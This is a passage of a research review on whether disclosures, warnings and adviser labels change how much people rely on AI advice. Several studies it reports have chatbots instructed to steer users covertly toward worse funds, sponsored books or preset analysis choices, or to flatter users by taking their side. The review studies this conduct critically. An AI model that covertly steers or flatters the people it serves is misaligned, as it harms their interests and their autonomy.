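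A simpler explanation also fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's results. People may check a source more carefully when they think it is biased against their side, even if they have no wish to defend a party. A tenant might likewise read a landlord's summary of housing law more carefully than a tenants' union's. The extra checking doesn't necessarily lead to the right answer, since people also resist an AI more when it argues truthfully for the experts' view.

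The arguing might be a result of resistance rather than its cause, because people who remain unconvinced have more to argue about. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about it only after people had given their final opinions, so their study can't show which came first. The disclosure also made people see the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as colder, but it didn't make them noticeably angrier. They judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A campaign that discloses its chatbot's purpose may therefore lose goodwill as well as influence.

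Demand characteristics may also have inflated these effects, since someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may not want to report that it succeeded. In Orchinik and Rand's first study, people also chose which of two housing charities should receive $100, which gave them a practical reason to answer sincerely, but the published result averages this choice with four attitude questions. Two other recent experiments disclosed a commercial interest and recorded people's choices.

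### Does it help to disclose that somebody stands to profit?

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds. Of the 3,700 people in the experiment, 1,200 were investors who received advice from a chatbot. Each investor had 100 units of play money in each of six periods, which the researchers later converted into pounds. They first decided how much to invest per period, then chose a fund:

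| | Charge on each purchase | Charge on the final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 2 units | 9% |
| Fund B | 6 units | 3% |

Both funds tracked the same imaginary index, so the better choice depended only on the charges and the amount invested:

final value = (amount invested − purchase charge) × (1 − final charge) × growth of the index

Someone who invests 50 units per period does better with fund A, because 48 × 0.91 is 43.7 while 44 × 0.97 is 42.7. Someone who invests 100 does better with fund B, which yields 91.2 compared with 89.2 for fund A. Index growth multiplies both results equally, so the market doesn't affect which fund is better. This makes it clear when an investor has followed bad advice.

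The researchers instructed the chatbot to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Some investors read only that the chatbot was an AI adviser. Others read that it came from their bank, and that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose.

| | Chose the better fund |
|---|---|
| No advice | 63.7% |
| Chatbot promoted the worse fund, no interest disclosed | 34.4% |
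| Chatbot promoted the worse fund, bank's interest disclosed | 35.2% |
| Chatbot promoted the better fund, no interest disclosed | 87.2% |
| Chatbot promoted the better fund, bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% |

The disclosure made no significant difference in either direction. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, its advice lowered the rate of correct choices by about 29 points. Within the margin of error, the disclosure could have reduced that harm by up to about 9 points or increased it by up to about 7. Disclosure didn't help more capable investors either. Without advice, those who invested at least 67 units per period chose correctly 87.7% of the time. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, this fell to 48.4% without the disclosure and 47.9% with it.

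However, the disclosure didn't tell investors which fund would earn the bank its bonus, how large the bonus was, or that the chatbot had instructions to promote a fund. Some may have assumed that the bank would gain if they chose well. In a press release, the University of Bayreuth (2026) quoted Herweg as saying that it isn't enough to be transparent about the use of AI. All of these investors knew that their adviser was an AI, so the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that an incomplete statement of the bank's interest failed to protect them.

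Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, used a clearer disclosure. They asked people to pick an e-book from a large catalog with a chatbot's help, after randomly designating a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot was told to promote those books and people received no warning, 61.2% chose a sponsored book. When people read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those books, 55.5% did. Among people who instead used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books listed first, 22.4% chose one.

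The fall of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, though the true fall could be as large as 12 points. The comparison is also less reliable because Salvi and colleagues tested the chatbot without a warning in January and the one with a warning in February, so random assignment could not balance the two groups.

People choosing books also had less reason to resist the chatbot than the investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment did. The sponsored books were picked at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and a reader who noticed the label might sensibly have chosen one anyway. Neither experiment tested a clear disclosure when following the chatbot would cost people money. Researchers could test this by repeating Greubel and colleagues' experiment and telling investors which fund the chatbot was told to promote.

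Even clear labels may leave much of a chatbot's persuasion undisclosed. In Salvi and colleagues' transcripts, the tactic most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book was adding doubts and caveats about the other books. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" beside a novel may discount the chatbot's praise for it, but the label doesn't indicate that the chatbot's criticism of other novels may also be biased.

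## Does presenting AI beside a human adviser change whose advice people follow?

Telling people that advice comes from an AI instead of a human can make them use it more or less often, depending on the task and on who the human is. People tend to use advice from whichever source they expect to be better at the task. What they say about the two sources is a much less reliable predictor of whose advice they follow. In some experiments, people preferred or trusted one adviser more but followed the other at least as much.

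Some researchers show everyone the same advice and change only whether it is labelled as coming from an AI or a person, so any difference in how people respond must come from the label. Others compare real advice from an AI with real advice from a person. This is closer to ordinary life, but the advice also differs in content, length and quality.

### Why did early studies disagree?

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In a passage quoted in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, they observe that people often choose human forecasters even though statistical formulas predict the future better. Seeing a formula fail seems to be one reason. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarizes the 2015 finding by saying that people stop relying on a system after they see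 it make a mistake.

Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation". Their participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The two findings are compatible, since someone can start with high expectations of an algorithm and lose them after seeing it make mistakes.

How the human adviser is described also affects whose advice people follow. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who Is the Expert?*, produced algorithm appreciation in one experiment and algorithm aversion in another by changing only how they described the human and the algorithm. The adviser that seemed more competent had more influence. A result such as "people prefer AI advice" is therefore incomplete without a description of the human adviser, who could be a financial professional or a stranger on the internet.

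### Whether to use advice, and how much

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest test of the label alone in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* They gave 436 Americans one of four tasks: naming the period of a painting, recognizing a city from a photo, spotting sarcasm in online posts, or guessing from census data whether somebody earned at least $50,000. People answered on a sliding scale between two options, saw advice, and answered again.

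Half of the participants read that the advice came from an AI, and half that it came from a human. The researchers had actually built all of it from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants. Everyone read that the source was 80% accurate. The two versions differed only in the label and a small icon of a computer or a person.

| Task | Source people thought would do better | Changed their answer after "human" advice | Changed their answer after "AI" advice |
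|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Cities | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Income | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm | Human | 39.8% | 34.0% |

In each task, the label moved people about six percentage points toward the source they expected to be better. The researchers counted an answer as changed if the slider moved at least 3.5% of its length. In their regression, when belief in the adviser's superiority was one standard deviation stronger, the odds of changing an answer were about 28% higher. Someone who would otherwise change half their answers would then change about 56% of them.

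Once people had decided to use the advice, the label made no detectable difference to how much they changed their answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage model. In the "activation" stage, a person decides whether to use the advice, and beliefs about the adviser matter. In the "integration" stage, the person decides how much to change their answer, which depends on other factors, such as their initial confidence and whether the advice agrees with them.

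A small difference in average weight of advice can therefore come entirely from the activation stage. If everyone who uses advice about paintings moved 60% of the way toward it, the activation rates in the table would give an average weight of 0.31 for the AI label and 0.28 for the human one.

The evidence for the activation stage is stronger than the evidence for the integration stage. Vodrahalli and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but the people who changed their answers under the AI label may differ slightly from those who did so under the human label. If the AI label led some hesitant people to make small changes, their answers could have hidden a larger effect on everyone else. The researchers also measured beliefs about the adviser without varying them, so a person's belief could partly reflect something else, such as interest in technology.

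The model did fit reasonably well when the researchers tested it on 37 dermatologists, who decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion after seeing a real AI system's prediction labelled as coming from either AI or a human. They changed their answer 29.7% of the time when the label said AI and 29.8% when it said human. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to use the advice, whichever label it had. But the "human" was anonymous, while a dermatologist who wants a second opinion would normally ask a colleague whose judgment they know.

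### Can a claim about accuracy win people over?

If people use the adviser they think is better, developers might increase reliance on a good AI simply by stating how accurate it is. Ming Yin and colleagues tested this with a task about speed dating, in which people predicted whether someone would want to see their date again. He and colleagues summarize the results:

| Stated accuracy of the AI | Final answers that agreed with the AI |
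|---|---|
| None given | About 75% |
| 60% or 70% | No change |
| 90% or 95% | About 80% |

Stating a very high accuracy increased reliance, but by far too little if the figure was true. Someone who agrees with a 95% accurate system in only 80% of cases can score at most 85%, because even if they reject all of its wrong answers (5% of cases), they also reject right answers in another 15%. Copying the AI every time would score 95%. The stated figure stopped having an effect when people learned midway through how accurate the AI had been on their own cases.

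Perhaps people don't understand what the percentages mean. He and colleagues tried to make them clearer with analogies, as a developer might compare a 75% accurate system with a weather forecast that is right three days in four. They had 281 people assess loan applications with an AI's help, then tested analogies from several topics on another 248. The analogies slightly improved some ratings of trust but didn't improve reliance or performance, even among people who were bad with numbers.

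He and colleagues suspect that their participants overestimated their own ability. This is plausible, because people deciding whether to take advice compare the adviser with themselves as well as with other advisers. Someone who believes they judge loans correctly 85% of the time has no reason to follow a system that is right 75% of the time, even if they fully understand that number. It might be more useful to tell people how accurate they are themselves.

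Showing people good advice may improve their attitudes more than describing it does. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, but researchers at the Wharton School found that they felt more positive about it after seeing how good it could be. They might still not act on the advice, and other experiments give good reason to check whether they would.

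### Do people follow the adviser they prefer?

In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 people in three experiments with real money at stake received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Those advised by ChatGPT followed the recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional.

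The paper attributes this to uncertainty about what AI can do, which people resolve only when they see the recommendations. People choose between advisers by reputation, but once they see a recommendation, they can also consider how sensible it looks. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) similarly found no general preference for human answers when people evaluated specific responses to economic questions.

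This distinction may account for some of the conflicting results about finance. In a study of 3,600 Americans by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi, described in the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), people preferred human analysts' forecasts of the S&P 500 to an AI's. Most people can't assess a bare number like a stock index forecast for themselves, so they have little besides its source to judge it by. When a recommendation comes with reasons, they can judge those too.

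Preferences still matter if they determine whom people ask. Someone who always goes to a human banker will never find out that they would have followed ChatGPT. But people don't always ask the adviser they trust most. The graduate students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* avoided teaching assistants and instructors because they feared looking incompetent, and turned to AI because it was private and available at 2 a.m. These reasons have little to do with the quality of the advice, though a study of only eight students can't show how common they are.

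In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a large European savings bank gave its customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, and that advice was no worse. Because the bank's own customers were making investment decisions, this is some of the most realistic evidence that a human presence can increase reliance. It doesn't show that people would follow a banker working without AI more than they would follow an AI.

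### More trust in the AI, but the same donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI and human advice affected a decision about charity. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The researchers told everyone truthfully which kind of adviser they had.

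People rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by nearly a full standard deviation (0.92). They also rated it as more rational and more convincing. But they didn't donate significantly different amounts:

| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words from the adviser | 525 | 65 | |
| Adviser affirmed what the person planned to do | 87% | 47% | |
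| Adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | |
| Average final donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. By a rough calculation from the published figures, people who talked to the AI might have given from £8 less to £3 more than those who talked to a human, and from £10 less to £1 more than those who had no advice. Still, the results show no sign of the large difference in behavior that one might expect when trust differs by nearly a standard deviation.

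The conversations suggest why. The AI usually endorsed what people already planned to do, and agreeing with people can earn their trust without changing their decisions. Participants thought both AI and human advisers were less manipulative the more agreeable they seemed (r of about −0.4). People's initial plans predicted most of the variation in their final donations. When advisers named an amount, the AI and the humans suggested almost the same one, so following the advice of either would have led to similar donations.

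Charts of an AI's values, like those Gao and colleagues showed to writers, may not match the advice the AI gives in conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving an average of about £37. A chart based on its direct answers would have shown users an extremely generous AI, but the AI they talked to mostly went along with their own plans.

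The human advisers in the experiment look weaker than people's usual sources of advice because they were strangers recruited for the study and wrote only about an eighth as much as the AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the AI would fare against a knowledgeable friend. In addition, 36% of the people advised by humans didn't believe they were talking to a human, though excluding those pairs left the main results unchanged.

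Other studies of moral decisions have found mixed results. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. They also cite Babin and Chauhan, who found that preference and behavior matched in economic games, where people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it.

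### AI advisers that argue for an answer

Maier and colleagues' AI had no instructions to promote a particular donation. When researchers tell advisers which answer to argue for, AI seems to have a clear advantage over ordinary people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discuss some of them with an adviser, and then answer again. In the experiment that compared AI with human advisers, people followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A record of being right also raised the AI's influence more than the humans'.

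Greubel and colleagues found a similar difference in the experiment on index funds. Human advisers who earned a bonus for steering investors toward a particular fund influenced people's choices, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

Neither result shows that people prefer advice with an AI label. A chatbot can produce a long, fluent argument for any answer within seconds, while another participant may not understand the question. Jones and colleagues found that live conversations with an AI were much more persuasive than the AI's answer alone, which suggests that the argument accounted for much of the effect. To separate the argument from the label, researchers could have people talk to the same AI and tell half of them that it was a human expert, though that would require deception.

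These experiments also show that a study measuring only trust can miss how much advice influences people. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), for example, showed 285 Americans advice, written in three styles, about imaginary financial problems. Participants rated, among other things, how much they would trust the advice and how likely they would be to rely on it. Such ratings can show which style people find appealing. But if Maier and colleagues had collected only ratings, they might have concluded that the AI had more influence than the human advisers. If *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* had recorded only which adviser people chose, it would have suggested that ChatGPT had less influence than a professional.

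When people say whether they would rely on an adviser, they are only predicting their own behavior. Their actual decisions can also mislead, because an adviser may seem influential when it merely recommends what they already intended to do. Researchers can avoid this by varying the advice at random.

### Influence that people don't mention

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method and found that experts followed an AI's advice most of the time but rarely mentioned it. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end a program that advised farmers.

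*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an analysis that involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to a farm's operating costs. This kind of choice can decide the result, because a program that raises harvests by making farmers spend much more may look successful on the first measure and wasteful on the second.

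For each choice, the researchers randomly decided which option the agent would favor, and the participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions also required it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The experts chose the option that the agent favored 86% of the time. A coin flip set the agent's preference, so people who ignored it would still have matched it about half the time. The agent's effect is therefore the difference between how often experts chose an option when the agent favored it (86%) and when it favored the alternative (14%), or 72 percentage points. The agent's preference also raised by 53 percentage points the rate at which experts abandoned a side they had already taken.

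The agent's preference on the final question, whether to expand or end the program, shifted recommendations by 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = .069). But its preferences on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and included only 50 people, so the exact figure may not replicate. If the pattern is real, an expert could resist the agent's opinion on the final question and still reach the conclusion that its earlier advice had made likely.

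Afterwards, more than half of the experts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated points the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they weren't simply forgetful.

This doesn't prove that the experts were unaware of the agent's influence. A statistician who has to justify a method will normally give technical reasons for it, so some experts may have known that they were deferring to the agent and seen no need to say so. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been persuaded or may just have gone along with the agent. Researchers could ask participants what they would have chosen without the agent to find out which.

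People without special expertise also tend to leave AI out of their explanations. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants explained decisions that an AI had tried to influence, such as whether to donate money. They mostly gave practical or personal reasons and mentioned the AI less often, although 48% of one group did mention it. An explanation such as "I want to help" doesn't show whether the person is giving their real reason or repeating one that the AI encouraged.

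Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment has other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 participants had started, as KIberblick notes. They also had no human adviser for comparison, so people might follow a senior colleague just as readily. And since both options were defensible, an expert who deferred to the AI saved some time without making an obvious mistake. Deferring would do harm if thousands of analysts used the same model and all made the same debatable choice, while their reports presented it as independent judgments.

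## Do these messages make people rely on AI better, or only less?

When these messages change reliance at all, they mostly make people rely on AI less. In most experiments with warnings and disclaimers, people did not become clearly better at telling good advice from bad, and in some they became worse. Making people think before they accept advice, or timing explanations according to how much they currently trust the AI, can work better, but these methods take time or need information that most products don't have.

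### Why can less reliance lead to worse decisions?

In an invented example, someone answers 100 two-option questions. Alone, they would get 60 right. The AI gets 80 right, and the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The AI is right and the person wrong on 32 questions, and the reverse is true on 12. They agree on the other 56, so the advice makes no difference there.

At first the person switches to the AI's answer in 75% of disagreements. A blunt warning lowers this to 50%, whether the AI is right or wrong. A selective warning would have the same effect on wrong advice but leave right advice alone:

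| | Right advice accepted (of 32) | Wrong advice accepted (of 12) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 24 | 9 | 75 |
| Blunt warning | 16 | 6 | 70 |
| Selective warning | 24 | 6 | 78 |

The blunt warning cuts overreliance by a third, so a study that counted only those mistakes would call it a success. But it also lowers the person's score by five points. When people accept right and wrong advice equally often, their score depends on how they compare with the AI:

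final score = own score + share of disagreements where they switch × (AI's score − own score)

A blunt warning therefore hurts people who are less accurate than the AI and helps people who are more accurate. It could also be worthwhile if some mistakes are much worse than others. In the example, it prevents three harmful switches and eight helpful ones, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful switch does more than about 2.7 times as much damage as a missed correction.

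The selective warning improves discernment, the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. A study can measure discernment only if its AI gives both kinds. DiGiuseppe and Robison's AI argued only for the economists' view, so the people who resisted it after a partisan warning kept more of their misconceptions. They were also less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again. The same resistance would have protected them from an AI that argued for the misconceptions, but the experiment didn't include one.

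Co-writing has no correct answer, so Gao and colleagues count it as a gain when writers contribute more of their own words. That makes sense for a childhood memory, but less so for an email asking for leave, where the writer may just want a standard phrase. Gao and colleagues did not ask in their questionnaires whether people preferred what they had written. Researchers could get closer to measuring discernment by asking people to list some facts about their favorite festival, then mixing suggestions that fit those facts with suggestions that contradict them. A useful chart would lead people to reject mainly the contradictory suggestions.

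### Do disclaimers improve discernment?

The best evidence that these messages can make people rely on AI better comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and two photos of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions right about half of the time.

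One group saw plain advice with an explanation. Another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with the words the model had assigned a low probability highlighted in red and pink. In the fourth group, the advice supported an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which answer it meant. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when they had initially disagreed with it. The last column applies those rates to the invented example above.

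| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Score in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 74 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 77 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 72 |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 74 |

Withholding the answer reduced overreliance the most, but people also rejected more correct advice, so the score in the example would not change. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of correct to incorrect advice that people accepted (p = .04). This result is encouraging but tentative, because the researchers tested several measures in three arms, and people's final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between plain advice and any of the alternatives.

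The disclaimer's benefit also did not carry over to the jar task, where none of the three methods improved appropriate reliance. When the researchers withheld the final estimate, people moved toward good advice in 67% of cases, down from 91%, and toward bad advice in 57%, down from 85%. Some people probably didn't think it was worth doing the sum themselves.

A more familiar disclaimer had no detectable effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases and feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that always argued for the other diagnosis. Students who saw the warning quoted in the title changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't. Students followed the advice so rarely that a warning could hardly reduce their reliance on it. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so the experiment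 couldn't test whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad.

Teaching people about AI doesn't necessarily help them rely on it better. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, asked 36 Estonian high school students to solve eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, half of which was wrong. Students who had first read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right advice, compared with 19% in the control group. Their discernment, the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice, was 14 percentage points, compared with 25 in the control group.

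The procedure may have exaggerated this harm. Students had to say whether they would use the advice before they could solve a puzzle themselves, and those who declined could no longer choose ChatGPT's answer. A student might have declined the advice in order to check it, as the text recommended, and the researchers would have counted this as rejecting it.

In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), participants classified images with advice that became less accurate during the experiment. According to TRR 318, the researchers' center at Paderborn University, telling participants to be skeptical did not improve their performance either, and tended to make it worse.

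*Warning people about the risk of AI error* offers some evidence on the other side, reporting that a warning made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. In one experiment, 93% of the people who received information about errors said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who did not receive it. But people told to expect errors may be more willing to report them, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24% and 21%).

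Warnings might also change people's opinion of an AI without reducing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot was instructed to take their side. A banner that warned people the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but did not significantly reduce their belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

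The contrast is weaker than the title suggests. The banner lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, which just reached significance, and people's belief that they were right by 0.08, which did not. The two effects are almost the same size. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to treat an effect as negligible only if they could rule out anything as large as 0.15. They couldn't rule that out for either outcome, so the banner may have offered a little protection.

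### Does it help to make people think first?

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to request the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

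| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced thinking clearly reduced overreliance, but it barely changed the overall success rate. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that success on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to about 67%. People seem to have avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also used less of its good advice.

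People also found the forced-thinking designs more complex, and the more they trusted or liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Among people who enjoy mental effort, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% with these designs. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Srinivasan and Thomason later tested a pause that was used only when people seemed most likely to need it. Participants rated their trust in the AI after every question, and those who rated it above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the next piece of advice. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their decisions. But when people with low trust saw a message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds before it gave its advice, they did not get better at using it.

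Such pauses suit diagnosis better than autocomplete, because someone writing an email won't wait ten seconds for each phrase. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse. Gao and colleagues chose to show a chart before the task partly because this doesn't interrupt the writing.

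### When do explanations help?

Many people treat an AI's explanation as a sign that the AI is competent instead of using it to spot faulty reasoning. Welzel and Vincent describe research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while citing sources encouraged people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

The effort of checking may explain the difference. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations can reduce overreliance even when people aren't forced to think, and argues that the result depends on how hard the task is and how hard the explanation is to check. If a chatbot says a tax rule changed in 2019 and links to the right paragraph of the law, a reader can check the claim in seconds. If it gives three paragraphs of fluent reasoning instead, checking them may take as long as looking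 up the answer, so people are likely to skim them and accept the conclusion.

Explanations may also work better at some moments than at others. In other experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason gave people reasons to believe the AI when their trust was below 5 out of 10, and reasons it might be wrong when their trust was above 8. One of these experiments used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each arm answering science questions:

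| | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final accuracy at these moments | 58% | 68% |

People made fewer mistakes of both kinds here, which can't be achieved with a blunt warning. Similar experiments with a simulated AI, including some with doctors, found that always showing explanations helped less and sometimes made decisions worse.

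In the experiments on low trust with a simulated AI, people who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and part of the benefit may have come from that extra time. The comparison is also imperfect, because an explanation can change a person's trust on later questions. So the low-trust moments in the two groups may come from different kinds of people, even though the researchers assigned the groups at random.

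A bigger obstacle for real products is measuring how much a user trusts the AI. Few people would rate their trust after every answer, and when the researchers inferred trust from behavior instead, their estimates had a correlation of at most 0.51 with people's own ratings.

### Does paying people for correct answers help?

In many experiments, participants lose nothing by carelessly accepting AI advice, so they might be more careful if mistakes cost them money. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in three of their five experiments, which had 3,132 participants in total. People answered six questions about small details in films, such as the color of a turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which their AI was almost always wrong. Some participants gained 10 cents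 for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money when they declined.

In the third study, which had 843 participants, people who could consult the AI chose whether to do so on each question:

| | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
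| Times consulted the AI (of 6) | | | 5.3 | 4.5 |

Payment led people to consult the AI less and get more answers right, but it didn't restore their willingness to say "I don't know". Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. People with the AI answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right, so they would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

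People who could use the AI may not have realized how badly they were doing. When no payment was offered in an earlier study, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 among people without the AI and 76 among those who could use it. Payment hardly changed confidence when the AI was available. In the final study, people saw the AI's answer automatically, and the results were similar. Payment raised the share who declined from 1% to 7%, and correct answers from 7% to 14%.

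Because the AI was nearly always wrong, using it less was almost always an improvement. The experiments therefore can't show whether payment made people better at telling good advice from bad or just warier, in which case they would also reject more of a good AI's answers. Mixing right and wrong advice, as Bo and colleagues did, would settle this. Declining to answer would also be less valuable if the AI were usually right.

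### When is a blunt warning worth using?

The main argument for a blunt warning is that it is easy to add and barely slows people down. A company can add one sentence to any product without knowing which answers are wrong or how much each user trusts the AI. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the disclaimer added little time, while people took significantly longer over the advice when it had highlighting or left out the answer.

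A general warning also makes sense when the aim is to reduce an AI's influence whatever it says. A user might want that when talking to a political campaign's chatbot, or when writing something that should sound like them. A warning can also help when the AI is less accurate than its users, or when accepting a wrong answer would do far more harm than missing a right one.

The main argument against such a warning is that people still don't know which advice to refuse. This matters more as AI improves. If the AI in the invented example were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, the same warning would lower the person's score by almost nine points instead of five. A disclaimer could also backfire, since *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that some users may take an admission of possible error as a sign of honesty.

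Teaching people to question an AI's answers is one alternative. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention helped students better manage their use of a language model in a science task. Few people will study AI before using a chatbot, but a short warning can also be specific. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data reduced overreliance. A warning like that, or a note that an autocomplete favors Western holidays, gives people a reason to be careful with some suggestions and not others.

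## Do the effects hold in different countries?

People in some countries rely on AI more than people in others, at least on particular tasks. There is much less evidence on whether descriptions of an AI affect people differently across countries. In Gao and colleagues' study, people who saw the chart of the AI's values used less AI text in both India and the United States. But the study was too small to show that the chart works in each country separately, or better in one than the other. Most other experiments on messages tested people in a single country. For example, the two large research programs on warnings about political bias and persuasion included only Americans.

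Researchers can't randomly assign people to countries the way they assign them to messages. If Indians and Americans respond differently to the same chart, the cause might be culture, but it might also be language, age, or the kind of person who signs up for paid online studies in each place.

### How much AI text do Indian and American writers use?

Agarwal and colleagues compared 36 Indians and 29 Americans who wrote with GPT-4o's suggestions and saw no description of the AI. AI text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw, and Americans 19%.

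Gao and colleagues found a much wider gap. In their no-display arm, AI text made up 51.0% of Indians' essays and 21.9% of Americans'. Across all four arms, the averages were 44.0% and 17.7%. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, even if we count each person's two texts as one observation.

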